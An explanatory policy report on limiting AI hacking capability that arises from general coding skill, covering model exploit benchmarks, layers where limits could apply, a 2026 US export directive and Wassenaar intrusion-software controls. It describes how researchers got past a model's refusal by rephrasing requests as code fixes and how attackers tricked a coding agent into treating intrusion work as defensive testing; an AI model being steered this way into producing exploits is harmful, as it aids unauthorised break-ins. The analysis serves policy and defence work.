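# Limiting AI cyber capability when it comes from general coding ability

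## How a coding model comes to be able to hack, and where a limit could apply

Limits on AI cyber capability are laws, agreements or technical measures that aim to keep AI systems from helping people break into computers. They are hard to design because hacking skill comes with coding skill, which almost everybody wants. A language model that has learned to write, read and repair software can usually find weaknesses in it too, and the strongest models can turn those weaknesses into attacks, often without any training aimed at attacking. A government that wants models to be worse at hacking therefore seems to have to accept that they will be worse at coding, which means holding back general AI. Narrow limits are meant to avoid this by restricting one offensive part of the system, such as the attack tools, the specialised training data or who may run it, while leaving the training of general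 models alone.

### Finding, fixing and exploiting a flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make the software do what its owner does not allow. *Software Vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, similarly defines it as a weakness in code that an attacker could exploit. An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability to gain unauthorised access or cause an unauthorised effect. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the people who could fix it.

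*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 17-year-old vulnerability in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system. When another computer asks FreeBSD's file server for access, the server copies part of the request into a 96-byte block of memory, but the only length check allows up to 400 bytes. Anyone who can reach the server can therefore send up to 304 bytes too many, which overwrite neighbouring memory, including the address of the next instruction to run.

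Finding this flaw requires noticing that 400 bytes don't fit in a 96-byte space, and fixing it requires correcting the check. An attacker starts from the same observation but must also choose the surplus bytes so that they give the attacker control of the server instead of crashing it. This exploit reused fragments of FreeBSD's own code and was split across six requests because the fragments did not all fit in the space.

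So all three jobs start with working out what the code does and how that differs from what its author intended. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of a vulnerability's life as highly correlated. It uses past flaws from open-source projects to test AI agents, which are models that work in a loop, use tools and act on the results, on each stage in sequence. Finding flaws was the main bottleneck, but agents were quickly getting better at it. When given the input that caused the crash, Claude Opus 4.5, from the US developer Anthropic, produced an acceptable patch (a fix) in 82.3% of tasks. When it had to find a flaw first, the rate fell to 19.2%, partly because spending was capped at $10 per task; without the cap, it reached 34.1%. On a larger set of tasks, OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 managed 87.1% when given the input and 65.9% when it had to find a flaw first.

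Exploiting a flaw takes more than finding it. An input that crashes a program proves that the flaw is real, but *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that it does not prove an attacker could do harm with it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) lists the remaining work: the attacker has to reason about how memory is laid out while the program runs, turn a small foothold, such as a few overwritten bytes, into a larger one, and get past defences such as address randomisation, which puts code in unpredictable places. If a limit could target part of hacking and leave ordinary coding intact, that part is probably somewhere in this work.

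However, defenders need that part too. In the FreeBSD case, reading the source suggested that a standard defence would catch the overflow, and only the attempt to write an exploit showed that the defence was missing on that path. A fix can also help an attacker. *CyberBinGym* (2026) gave agents compiled programs from before and after a patch, without source code, and the strongest agent recovered the flaw in 88% of tasks and exploited it in 20%. On a matched set of 20 tasks, access to the patched version raised the number of successful exploits from two to five. The sample is small, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but security engineers would expect an increase.

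### The Mythos Preview results

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026. Carlini and colleagues, who work at the company, write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have its hacking capabilities. They say these came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching. This is usually called emergent cyber capability, meaning skill at hacking tasks that a model gains from general training rather than from training on those tasks.

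In March, Anthropic reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity. Opus 4.6 managed to turn them into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000. Anthropic concluded that defenders had the advantage for the moment, but that the gap between finding and exploiting vulnerabilities was unlikely to last very long. This forecast was safer than it sounds, because Anthropic staff had been using an early Mythos Preview since 24 February. On a formalised version of the same test, against Firefox 147, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. In 29 more attempts it gained control of the processor's registers, which falls short of running code of its choice.

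Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes the test. The model was given 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had found and made five attempts from each, so its 181 successes in 250 attempts are a rate of about 72%. To succeed, it had to read a secret and copy it elsewhere, which a web page's JavaScript cannot normally do. The target was the browser's JavaScript engine in a test harness, without the sandbox that separates a compromised page from the rest of the machine, so none of the 181 successes would have taken over an ordinary user's computer unaided. The improvement in skill looks real, but it is narrower than the count of 181 suggests, because almost every success used the same two bugs. With those two removed, Mythos Preview still did better than its predecessors, and overall it used four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and unreliably.

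The second set of results comes from OSS-Fuzz, a Google programme that tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of random inputs. Anthropic ran its models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into about a thousand of these projects and graded the worst crash on five tiers, from a basic crash (tier 1) to complete control over what the program does next (tier 5). Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 about 100 times and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and a handful at tiers 3 and 4. It also reached tier 5, which neither earlier model did, in ten of the roughly 7,000 runs, a low rate, and all ten were on fully patched software.

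These results come from the developer's own tests, but outside evidence supports them on exploitation. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) pools about fifteen cyber benchmarks and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. Epoch was less sure about vulnerability discovery, because spending on bug-hunting rose sharply at the same time. Wang and colleagues tested models on the 898 vulnerabilities in ExploitGym with standard defences switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120 and Opus 4.6 on 15. Because a second company's general model came fairly close, the result is less likely to be an accident of one training run.

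The claim that Mythos Preview's hacking skill emerged without explicit training needs more care than the scores, since outsiders cannot inspect the training. It means that nobody at Anthropic aimed at the skill, but the model may still have read a great deal about it. Mythos Preview learned partly from public internet data, and many exploits are published online. Carlini and colleagues mention that in a few cases, when they asked it to exploit known Linux flaws, the model referred to published walkthroughs. Anthropic goes further in *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, saying that it intentionally avoided training that later model on cyber tasks and that the model still improved substantially at them.

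Part of the reason hacking ability appears suddenly may be that an exploit is a chain of steps that all have to work. If a chain has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it will complete about 1% of chains. At 97% per step, it will complete more than half. Real steps are not independent and a model can retry, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show how a moderate gain in general reliability could look like a new ability. The same gain also makes a coding agent useful on long jobs.

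### The layers of an AI system that can attack

If hacking skill comes with general training, a narrow limit has to apply either outside that training or to a small part of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides AI development into stages, and most proposals for narrow limits apply to one of them.

In pretraining, a model learns from billions or trillions of examples, including ordinary source code, bug reports and exploit write-ups. Developers could limit cyber capability here by keeping exploit collections and malware out of the data and leaving the rest of the code in. The developer of a model called Beam already does this, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and still rates the model's autonomous offensive capability as "competent but clearly bounded". The filter's effect is unknown because there is no unfiltered version of Beam to compare. Better-controlled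 evidence exists for other subjects. In the *Deep Ignorance* (2025) experiments, filtering removed proxy knowledge about biological threats with minor effects on general ability. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. A model with a billion parameters then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning data to regain that knowledge as it did after filtering alone. Both studies concern facts, though, and a model that reads code well enough to fix the FreeBSD server can see that 400 is more than 96 without having read any exploit write-ups.

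During post-training, developers turn the raw model into an assistant and train it to refuse certain requests. A rule at this stage would restrict which requests the model fulfills but leave its underlying ability unchanged. Such a rule is weak for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because users can train the refusals away.

Part of post-training happens in training environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring where a model learns by trial and reward. In a coding task, the model might be rewarded when its code passes the tests. In a hacking task, it might be rewarded for retrieving a secret from a protected machine, which is how ExploitGym scores attempts. A limit would restrict environments that reward a break-in, but not those that reward working software. Tasks that fall between the two are harder to classify. In CyberGym-E2E, for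 example, an agent has to crash a program and then repair it, and a developer could reward either step.

Developers or users can also take a finished general model and train it further for security work. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes one such fine-tune, made from a small open-weight model, that kept strong general abilities. Limits on these fine-tunes would restrict making or sharing the specialised version, but the original model could still circulate. They would not have applied to Mythos Preview, which is not a fine-tune of this kind.

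The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of planning and acting. The choice of scaffold matters a good deal. Shi and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two scaffolds, and it crashed the target in 18.1% of tasks in one and 9.3% in the other. Both were general coding scaffolds, however, and the Mythos Preview tests used an ordinary coding agent with a very short prompt. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a real operation in which attackers built their own framework around a commercial coding agent and tricked the model into treating the work as defensive testing. A limit at this layer would restrict attack frameworks and exploitation tools, but not the model or everyday coding agents.

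A limit can also apply at deployment, the last stage, by restricting who may use the system, for which requests, and under whose supervision. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into prohibited uses such as writing computer worms, high-risk dual uses such as developing exploits, and dual uses such as looking for vulnerabilities. It gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners for defensive work, under the name Project Glasswing. Deployment limits don't remove any capability from the model. They work only if users have to go through someone who enforces them, which is no longer the case once the weights are public.

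A restriction at any of these layers could fail by being too broad. If it halves both exploit-writing and general coding ability, it is in effect a limit on general AI. It could also work well for an honest developer but be of little use between rivals, who would each have to trust the other's word. The questions for narrow limits are therefore whether a restriction can lower offensive capability much more than general coding ability, and whether others can check that it is obeyed.

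## The argument that limits short of the whole model cannot work

Sceptics about narrow limits argue as follows.

1. Offensive skill comes with coding skill, so a general model that writes and repairs software well can already do much of an attacker's work.
2. The specialised layers, such as an attack scaffold, a cyber fine-tune or a collection of exploits to train on, are cheap to add to such a model.
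3. These layers are easy to hide, because they consist of files and fairly ordinary computing.
4. Narrow limits therefore bind only the law-abiding. Criminals and hostile states add the missing layer in private, while defenders go without it.

The first premise fails if developers can remove offensive skill from a model and leave its coding skill mostly intact. The second depends on how quickly an attacker can rebuild a restricted part, and the third on what outsiders could monitor. These two are linked, since a rebuilding project that took a hundred specialists two years would be hard to hide. The conclusion also depends on what states could agree on, because a rule that rival governments accepted and enforced would restrict more than just the law-abiding.

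Even if all four steps hold, it follows only that partial limits fail. Two groups that rely on large parts of the argument draw opposite conclusions from it. One would limit the training of general models, and the other would not limit capability.

### Limiting general training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group, wants to halt AI development before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They mainly fear that such an AI would escape human control and cause human extinction, and are less concerned about cyberattacks. But the treaty would also cap the general training that hacking skill comes from.

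The caps are in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses. States would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring from a coalition led by the US and China, and smaller runs would need neither. Post-training would have its own cap of 10²³ FLOP. These limits are low. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars, and the near-frontier models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took four to five times as much computing.

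A cap on computing alone would weaken over time, because the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. After two years, a training run at the limit would achieve what takes about nine times as much computing today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into better general training methods, with exemptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They would require anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, to keep it in a monitored facility.

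MIRI would prefer to limit dangerous capabilities directly, but developers can estimate how much computing a model's training will use in advance and find out what the model can do only afterwards. This argument is fairly strong for hacking, given how Mythos Preview acquired its skill. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who might train another, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive. They also don't think better defences are enough. Defenders may eventually secure all critical systems, but before then there will probably be a period when AI can attack those that are still unsecured.

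The draft also addresses the worry that limits would bind only the law-abiding. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They want a US-Chinese coalition to hold back countries that refuse to join, using sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupting AI projects. They concede that the political will for this does not exist, and that the halt would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the US lead.

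The proposed treaty could stop future models from becoming better at hacking, but it would do much less about current ones. People could go on using any model created before the agreement, however much computing went into it, so the hacking skill those models already have would remain available. Specialising them for attack would also remain easy. Training an eight-billion-parameter model on five billion tokens (fragments of text) takes about 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly a fortieth of the amount at which monitoring would begin.

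The first stage in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which comes before the full treaty, includes a joint US-Chinese commitment not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. This commitment is itself a narrow limit, since it restricts how AI is used but not how it is trained.

### Leaving capability alone

Many security professionals take the other side. In June 2026 Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, led an open letter against a US order that restricted two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) lists other signatories, including Luta Security chief executive Katie Moussouris, Veracode co-founder Chris Wysopal and computer scientist Paul Vixie.

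In *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, Stamos, Aboukhadijeh and colleagues (2026) argue that a model has to recognise insecure code in order to write secure code, so nobody should count this ability as offensive. They add that Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the best American ones, and that the Chinese government probably has better private models. On this view, limiting American models mostly hurts defenders, who have decades of old code to repair and need to reach the flaws before attackers do.

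Some signatories doubt that governments should regulate AI at all, but the letter's common position is that any regulation should rest on scientific evaluations and go no further than public safety requires. The signatories also cite in Fable 5's favour the protections Anthropic had built in against offensive use, which are a narrow limit at deployment. So they object to restricting what models can do, but not to every restriction on how people use them.

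The argument's best point is that withdrawing one model achieves little if others can do the same job. This point is weaker when one model is well ahead, as Mythos Preview was by Epoch AI's estimate, because that model may offer attackers something they can't get elsewhere.

### The export directive of June 2026

The order that prompted the letter is the closest so far to a trial of a model-wide control, although it restricted access, not training. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, both built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general users and had strong safeguards against cyber misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners.

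Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Moussouris, quoted in Willison (2026), says that Fable 5 refused to review some code for security issues, and that the researchers then asked models to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that test the patches. This illustrates the sceptics' first premise, because such a script often has to trigger the flaw to show that the patch works, so a request for a repair can end in something close to an exploit.

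On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model. The requirement applied inside the United States too, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department had often used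 that regulation to send companies letters about chips, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented because it covered every foreign national anywhere.

Lawyers mainly doubted that using a model remotely is an export. US rules do treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so whether remote use counts depends on what the user receives. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three possibilities. A model's weights (its parameters) fit the rules best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer sends a prompt. Some outputs, such as information needed for a cyberattack, arguably count as controlled technology. Access to the running model fits worst. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014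 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power.

The government could reply that access leaks the technology, because a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to compiled programs, which the rules on release inside the country exclude even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from them. The doubters seem to have the stronger argument, but no court settled it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned.

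Other governments may set different limits. In October 2026, China published draft export controls on AI technology. Xie and Huang (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* that the controls would not cover foreign customers who use a restricted Chinese model through an app or a programming interface.

The US order lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick exempted selected organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Until he withdrew the order on 30 June, approved users could have Mythos 5 while the public could not have Fable 5, which had more safeguards. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Anthropic had promised to report security risks and work with the government on future releases, and the department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

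The shutdown appears to have protected little. Anthropic tested the technique from the Amazon report on other models and found that several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the open letter's signatories also said that other models could do the same. Rozenshtein relays a graver account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, who said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The public evidence doesn't show that Sacks was right about the danger. Even if he was, attackers could still use the other models, and defenders who relied on Fable 5 had lost it.

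Anthropic's eventual fix was to train a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. However, it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Some of the damage came from haste. With several months' notice, Anthropic could perhaps have built a system for checking nationality. It would have been only a partial solution, because many customers reach a model through other software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns companies that they may have to trace which internal tools call the model and which foreign employees or contractors use those tools.

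The episode is little evidence for or against MIRI's treaty, which would cover every developer and leave existing models in use. MIRI could fairly cite the substitutes as a reason to act globally. But the episode does show that a control on a whole model also restricts its harmless uses, which for a general model are most of them. The government found a milder option during the same weeks. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. This did not require anyone to withdraw a product that customers already depended on.

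### Delay as a reason for narrow limits

Defenders of narrow limits can accept much of the sceptical argument but reject its conclusion, which depends on the assumption that a limit must prevent attacks to be worth having. A limit may also help by delaying attackers or raising their costs. Anthropic defends its own safeguards this way in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company accepts that perfect resistance to bypasses is probably impossible. It aimed instead to make each bypass either narrow or very expensive, and to catch successful ones through monitoring. This position suits a company that wants to keep selling the model, but that commercial interest doesn't invalidate the reasoning.

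Extra expense and work deter some attackers more than others. An intelligence agency can probably absorb an extra million dollars and six months of work, while a criminal group that needs each attack to make money may give up or choose an easier target. Delay also helps because if defenders find and patch a vulnerability before an attacker has the means to exploit it, the attacker can no longer use it on any machine that received the patch. The dangerous period that Scher and colleagues describe, when AI can attack systems that nobody has yet secured, is also a reason to value a delay of a few months.

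Substitutes limit how long the delay can last. Scher and colleagues estimate six months for a US pause, which is close to the open letter's claim that Chinese models are only months behind, although the two groups want opposite policies. A limit that applies only to American models probably can't delay a determined attacker for much longer than that, and the delay will be shorter if the attacker can rebuild the restricted part sooner.

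The delay also has to fall mainly on attackers. A rule that delays attackers by three months and defenders by four makes things worse, and the June order may have come close to doing that. Giving a new model to defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, at least puts the delay on attackers. But it helps only where someone installs the patches. Even a year's head start would leave most of the flaws in place in old equipment that nobody updates.

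## Export controls on agent scaffolds and exploitation tools

Since 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, have agreed to require export licences for certain hacking tools. The controls define these tools by what they are designed to do, so they can apply to an AI agent as well as to a program that a person operates.

There is a good case for building on this precedent. Attack tools have far fewer harmless uses than general models, so licensing their export would hardly affect ordinary programmers. Officials already have the categories and procedures. Many buyers pay for hacking tools because they lack the engineers to make their own, so refusing a sale may leave them without any. Tools also improve the model's own performance, as Shi and colleagues showed by comparing two scaffolds.

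### How the Wassenaar Arrangement works

The Wassenaar Arrangement dates from 1996. Its 42 members include the US, Russia, India, Japan and nearly all of the EU, but not China or Israel. They keep one list of military items and another of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. As Lawfare explains, the lists apply only to transfers, not to developing, producing, possessing or using an item. Members change the lists by consensus, so any one can block an addition. Each government then has a lot of discretion over how it puts the change into its own law.

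A company that wants to sell a listed tool abroad applies to its own government for a licence. Officials consider what the tool does, who will receive it and for what purpose. If a Wassenaar member refuses to license a dual-use sale to a non-member, it tells the other members, which makes it harder for the buyer to get the same thing elsewhere. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026) counts at least 22 states outside both Wassenaar and the EU, including Israel, that apply the Wassenaar list or the EU's version of it.

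Even where implementation is reliable, it is slow compared with how quickly AI agents can change. EU law makes the EU's version of the Wassenaar list binding in every member state, but the EU first has to update it to reflect Wassenaar's decisions. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the European Commission made this update in September 2026 for decisions taken in 2025.

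### The 2013 entries on intrusion software

In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added entries on "intrusion software" to its dual-use list. They mainly had spyware in mind. Just Security gives the example of FinFisher, whose parent company told secret police agencies that it could covertly install spyware by exploiting weaknesses in how programs update themselves.

Software must meet two conditions to count as intrusion software. First, it must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures, such as address randomisation. Second, it must extract or change data, or alter a program's normal path so that the program runs instructions from outside. Debuggers and reverse-engineering tools do not count.

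The FreeBSD exploit that Mythos Preview wrote would probably qualify. It made the server run an attacker's instructions by reusing fragments of the server's own code, the usual way around a defence that stops a computer from running injected data. An attack on an old device with no defences might not qualify, even if it did more damage.

However, nobody needs a licence for intrusion software itself. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) instead has entries for what surrounds it:

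- systems, equipment and components specially designed or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software (entry 4.A.5)
- software specially designed or modified for the same purposes (4.D.4)
- technology, which here means technical information or assistance, for developing intrusion software (4.E.1.c).

So the export licence requirement covers the console from which an operator infects phones and reads their contents, but not the program installed on each phone. Members left the program off the list because anybody who crossed a border with an infected laptop might otherwise have broken the law, and because each piece of intrusion software is different, which makes it hard to define.

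This structure suits AI agents rather well because the entries describe tools that generate and deliver exploits. An agent may write a new exploit for every target, and no list could be updated fast enough to cover them all, but the agent itself is a fairly stable product.

### Researchers' objections and the exemptions of 2017

The digital-rights group Access Now defended the entries in 2015 as narrowly tailored to technologies whose only purpose is surveillance. Many security researchers disagreed, partly because the idea of intrusion software implicitly brings in vulnerabilities and exploits, which export controls had not covered before (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019, *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*). The entry on technology worried researchers most, because an explanation of how to exploit a flaw is often what persuades a vendor to fix it.

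They also worried about penetration testing, in which testers attack a client's systems, with permission, to find weak points. Testers use software that generates and delivers exploits, so the entries seemed to cover their everyday tools.

Four members of the US Congress raised more practical problems in a letter of July 2015, which SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement* quotes. Researchers often report flaws to a company's anonymous email address, so they cannot know who will read the message. If a foreign employee opens it, the researcher may have exported controlled technology without leaving the country. Companies might also have been unable to share information about threats with their own staff abroad.

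Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement responded in 2017 by exempting vulnerability disclosure (identifying and reporting flaws) and cyber incident response from the controls on technology. This dealt with the problem of reporting flaws to an anonymous inbox. But the exemption doesn't cover the controls on systems and software, so a researcher who can send a vendor an account of an exploit without a licence may still need one to export the program that generated it.

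Penetration testers benefited less from the change. Bromley and Brockmann report that companies still don't know how the controls apply when a tester writes an exploit to check a client's defences and never reports the flaw to anyone else. The British government's 2015 guidance remains the only national document specifically about the entries. One exploit seller said that direct contact with licensing officials had clarified the controls, but a lone researcher is less likely to have such contacts.

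### The US licence exception

The US took eight years to add the entries to its own rules. In October 2021 BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs US export controls, issued an interim rule, citing the tools' potential for surveillance, espionage and disruption. According to Mondaq's *BIS Revises Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Used for Malicious Cyber Activity*, the rule took effect in March 2022 and BIS revised it that May.

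The rule made the tools subject to control but let exporters send them to most places without a licence through an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). Under eCFR's *§ 740.22 Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, ACE does not cover exports to embargoed countries such as Iran or, with a few exceptions, to government users in a longer list of countries that includes China and Russia. Government users here include state-run airports, utilities and research institutes.

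Private users in China and Russia are mostly excluded too, but banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of US companies can receive the tools. Other private users there can receive them for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.

For any destination, an exporter also can't use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without permission from the system's owner, operator or administrator. For AI agents, this is probably the most useful idea in the rule, because a penetration test and a criminal intrusion may consist of the same commands, and the difference is permission.

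### The tests for software and technology

Two phrases largely determine whether the entries apply to an AI product. In 2026, Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) applied them to AI algorithms, training data and models.

Export controls on software use the test "specially designed or modified", which depends on the developer's purpose. A program does not meet this test just because somebody could use it to attack. Governments differ in how strictly they interpret the phrase, so the same product may need a licence in one country but not in another.

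Technical information usually needs a licence only if it is "required" to reach the performance or functions that make an item controlled. Brockmann concludes that basic machine-learning algorithms would rarely meet this test, even when the finished model would, because the algorithms have so many other uses. Similarly, an article about how agents plan their work is not required for an attack platform, but a design for the part that hides the platform from a particular monitoring program might be. The entry on technology for developing intrusion software may be broader because, unlike the neighbouring entries, it does not refer to the general note that contains the "required" test.

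Brockmann suggests looking for signs of purpose at each stage of development, such as the goals developers set for a model and how they selected and labelled its training data. For a scaffold, similar signs would be its built-in instructions, the attack tools that come with it and the tasks its developers tested it on. He accepts that this method has limits, because some products made for a wide range of uses still end up in sensitive systems, and controlling all of them would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

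Software that meets the test is still exempt if it is in the public domain, which means that its makers have released it without restricting further distribution. Mass-market software, which anyone can buy from stock without restriction and install without much help from the supplier, is also exempt. So are technology in the public domain and basic scientific research.

### Four tools under the wording

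A general coding agent falls outside the controls because its makers designed it for writing software. It can still write exploits if its model is strong enough, as the Mythos Preview tests showed. The controls could apply if a company rewrote the agent's instructions to attack networks, added tools for breaking in and sold the package abroad, because that version would be specially modified for the purpose. The original agent would remain outside the controls.

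An open-source penetration-testing agent is harder to classify. If it only scans for flaws and writes a report, the entries do not apply, because it does not generate or deliver intrusion software. If it also writes exploits and launches them, it fits the entry on software but is exempt as public-domain software because anyone can download it. The exemption would not cover a private version, so a company that added its own unpublished exploit-writing module and sold the result to a foreign client would probably need a licence, or an exception such as ACE.

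The entries fit a commercial autonomous attack platform best. Suppose a US company sells software that finds a way into a network, writes the exploit, installs an implant and then manages the captured machines. This product is designed to generate, deliver and command intrusion software. Under ACE, the company could send it without a licence to a German manufacturer or a Chinese bank that wants to test its own network. The company would need a licence to sell it to a Chinese ministry. It would also need one to sell to an allied intelligence agency that planned to break into systems without their owners' consent.

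A vendor that checks its customers and trains them to use the platform can't claim the mass-market exemption, but one that sells a self-installing version online to anybody with a credit card perhaps could. Encryption controls might still apply to the second vendor's product, depending on how it protects its communications.

The hardest of the four cases is a connector, a small program that lets a model operate an exploitation framework such as Metasploit, a widely used open-source collection of exploits and attack tools. The connector turns the model's requests for attacks into commands that the framework can run. A connector built only for this is arguably software specially designed to command or deliver intrusion software. Its developer could reply that it only passes messages and that the framework carries out the attack. If the connector can run any program on the computer, the developer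 has the better argument, because launching exploits is only one of its uses. That defense would be hard to make for a connector with a built-in menu for choosing exploits, setting targets and controlling captured machines.

The fact that the framework is open source would not settle whether a connector is controlled, because the control entry refers to intrusion software, not to the framework. But many developers publish their connectors, which puts them in the public domain. Refusing a licence for an unpublished connector may also achieve little, since a strong model can often enter the framework's commands itself.

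### Tools that stay on the seller's servers

The vendor of an attack platform could keep the software on servers in its own country and let foreign customers log in. Bromley and Brockmann report that states disagree about whether using software this way, without downloading it, counts as an export, and about who the exporter is when a tool passes through a cloud server. This gives vendors of attack agents an easy way around the controls. The June directive on Anthropic's models faced the same legal problem.

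Governments can write rules about remote use. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that remotely supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. That rule works because the chips have to cross a border first, so officials can attach conditions to their export. When a vendor hosts an attack platform in its own country, there is no such shipment to regulate, so a control would have to treat access itself as an export or license the vendor's service directly.

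### AI agents and the Pall Mall Process

France and the United Kingdom started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to deal with the market in "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities". The process produced a voluntary code of practice for states in April 2025. Bromley and Brockmann list 27 states that have endorsed the code, including the US, Japan and Germany but not China, Russia or Israel.

Endorsing states commit to using export controls on these capabilities where they apply, considering whether a buyer might use a tool for internal repression, and licensing sales only to a specific user for a lawful purpose. These commitments are more demanding than Wassenaar, which recommends no human-rights criteria for dual-use exports.

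The code does not define the capabilities it covers, but officials involved in the process have said they are focusing on spyware, hacking services, and vulnerabilities and exploits. The working definitions describe what a product or service does and do not exclude AI. Under them, the commercial attack platform is almost certainly included, because it gives its user remote access to a computer without the owner's consent. A company that uses an agent to break into systems for paying clients is selling a hacking service, as it would be if its staff did the work. Exploits for sale are covered whether a person or an AI wrote them.

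It is less clear whether the process covers general coding agents. A working definition from 2024 mentions the tools of intrusion companies and "similar high-end capabilities developed by other companies". A government could stretch this to cover a model as good at exploitation as Mythos Preview, but that reading would also cover products people buy mostly to write software. The process probably doesn't cover free open-source agents, because it is about a commercial market.

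Even when export controls clearly cover an agent, they may be the wrong instrument, because a hacking service can deliver stolen data without sending any controlled software abroad. Bromley and Brockmann mention Switzerland's licensing of private security firms as a possible model for controlling such services.

They also recommend more use of catch-all controls, which let a government require a licence for an unlisted item because of its intended user or purpose. This would help with agents that don't match any entry on a control list. The EU introduced such a control for surveillance tools in its 2021 regulation, but there are no reports that any member state has used it. It also covers only items designed for the covert surveillance of people, so it would not apply to an agent designed to shut down a power station.

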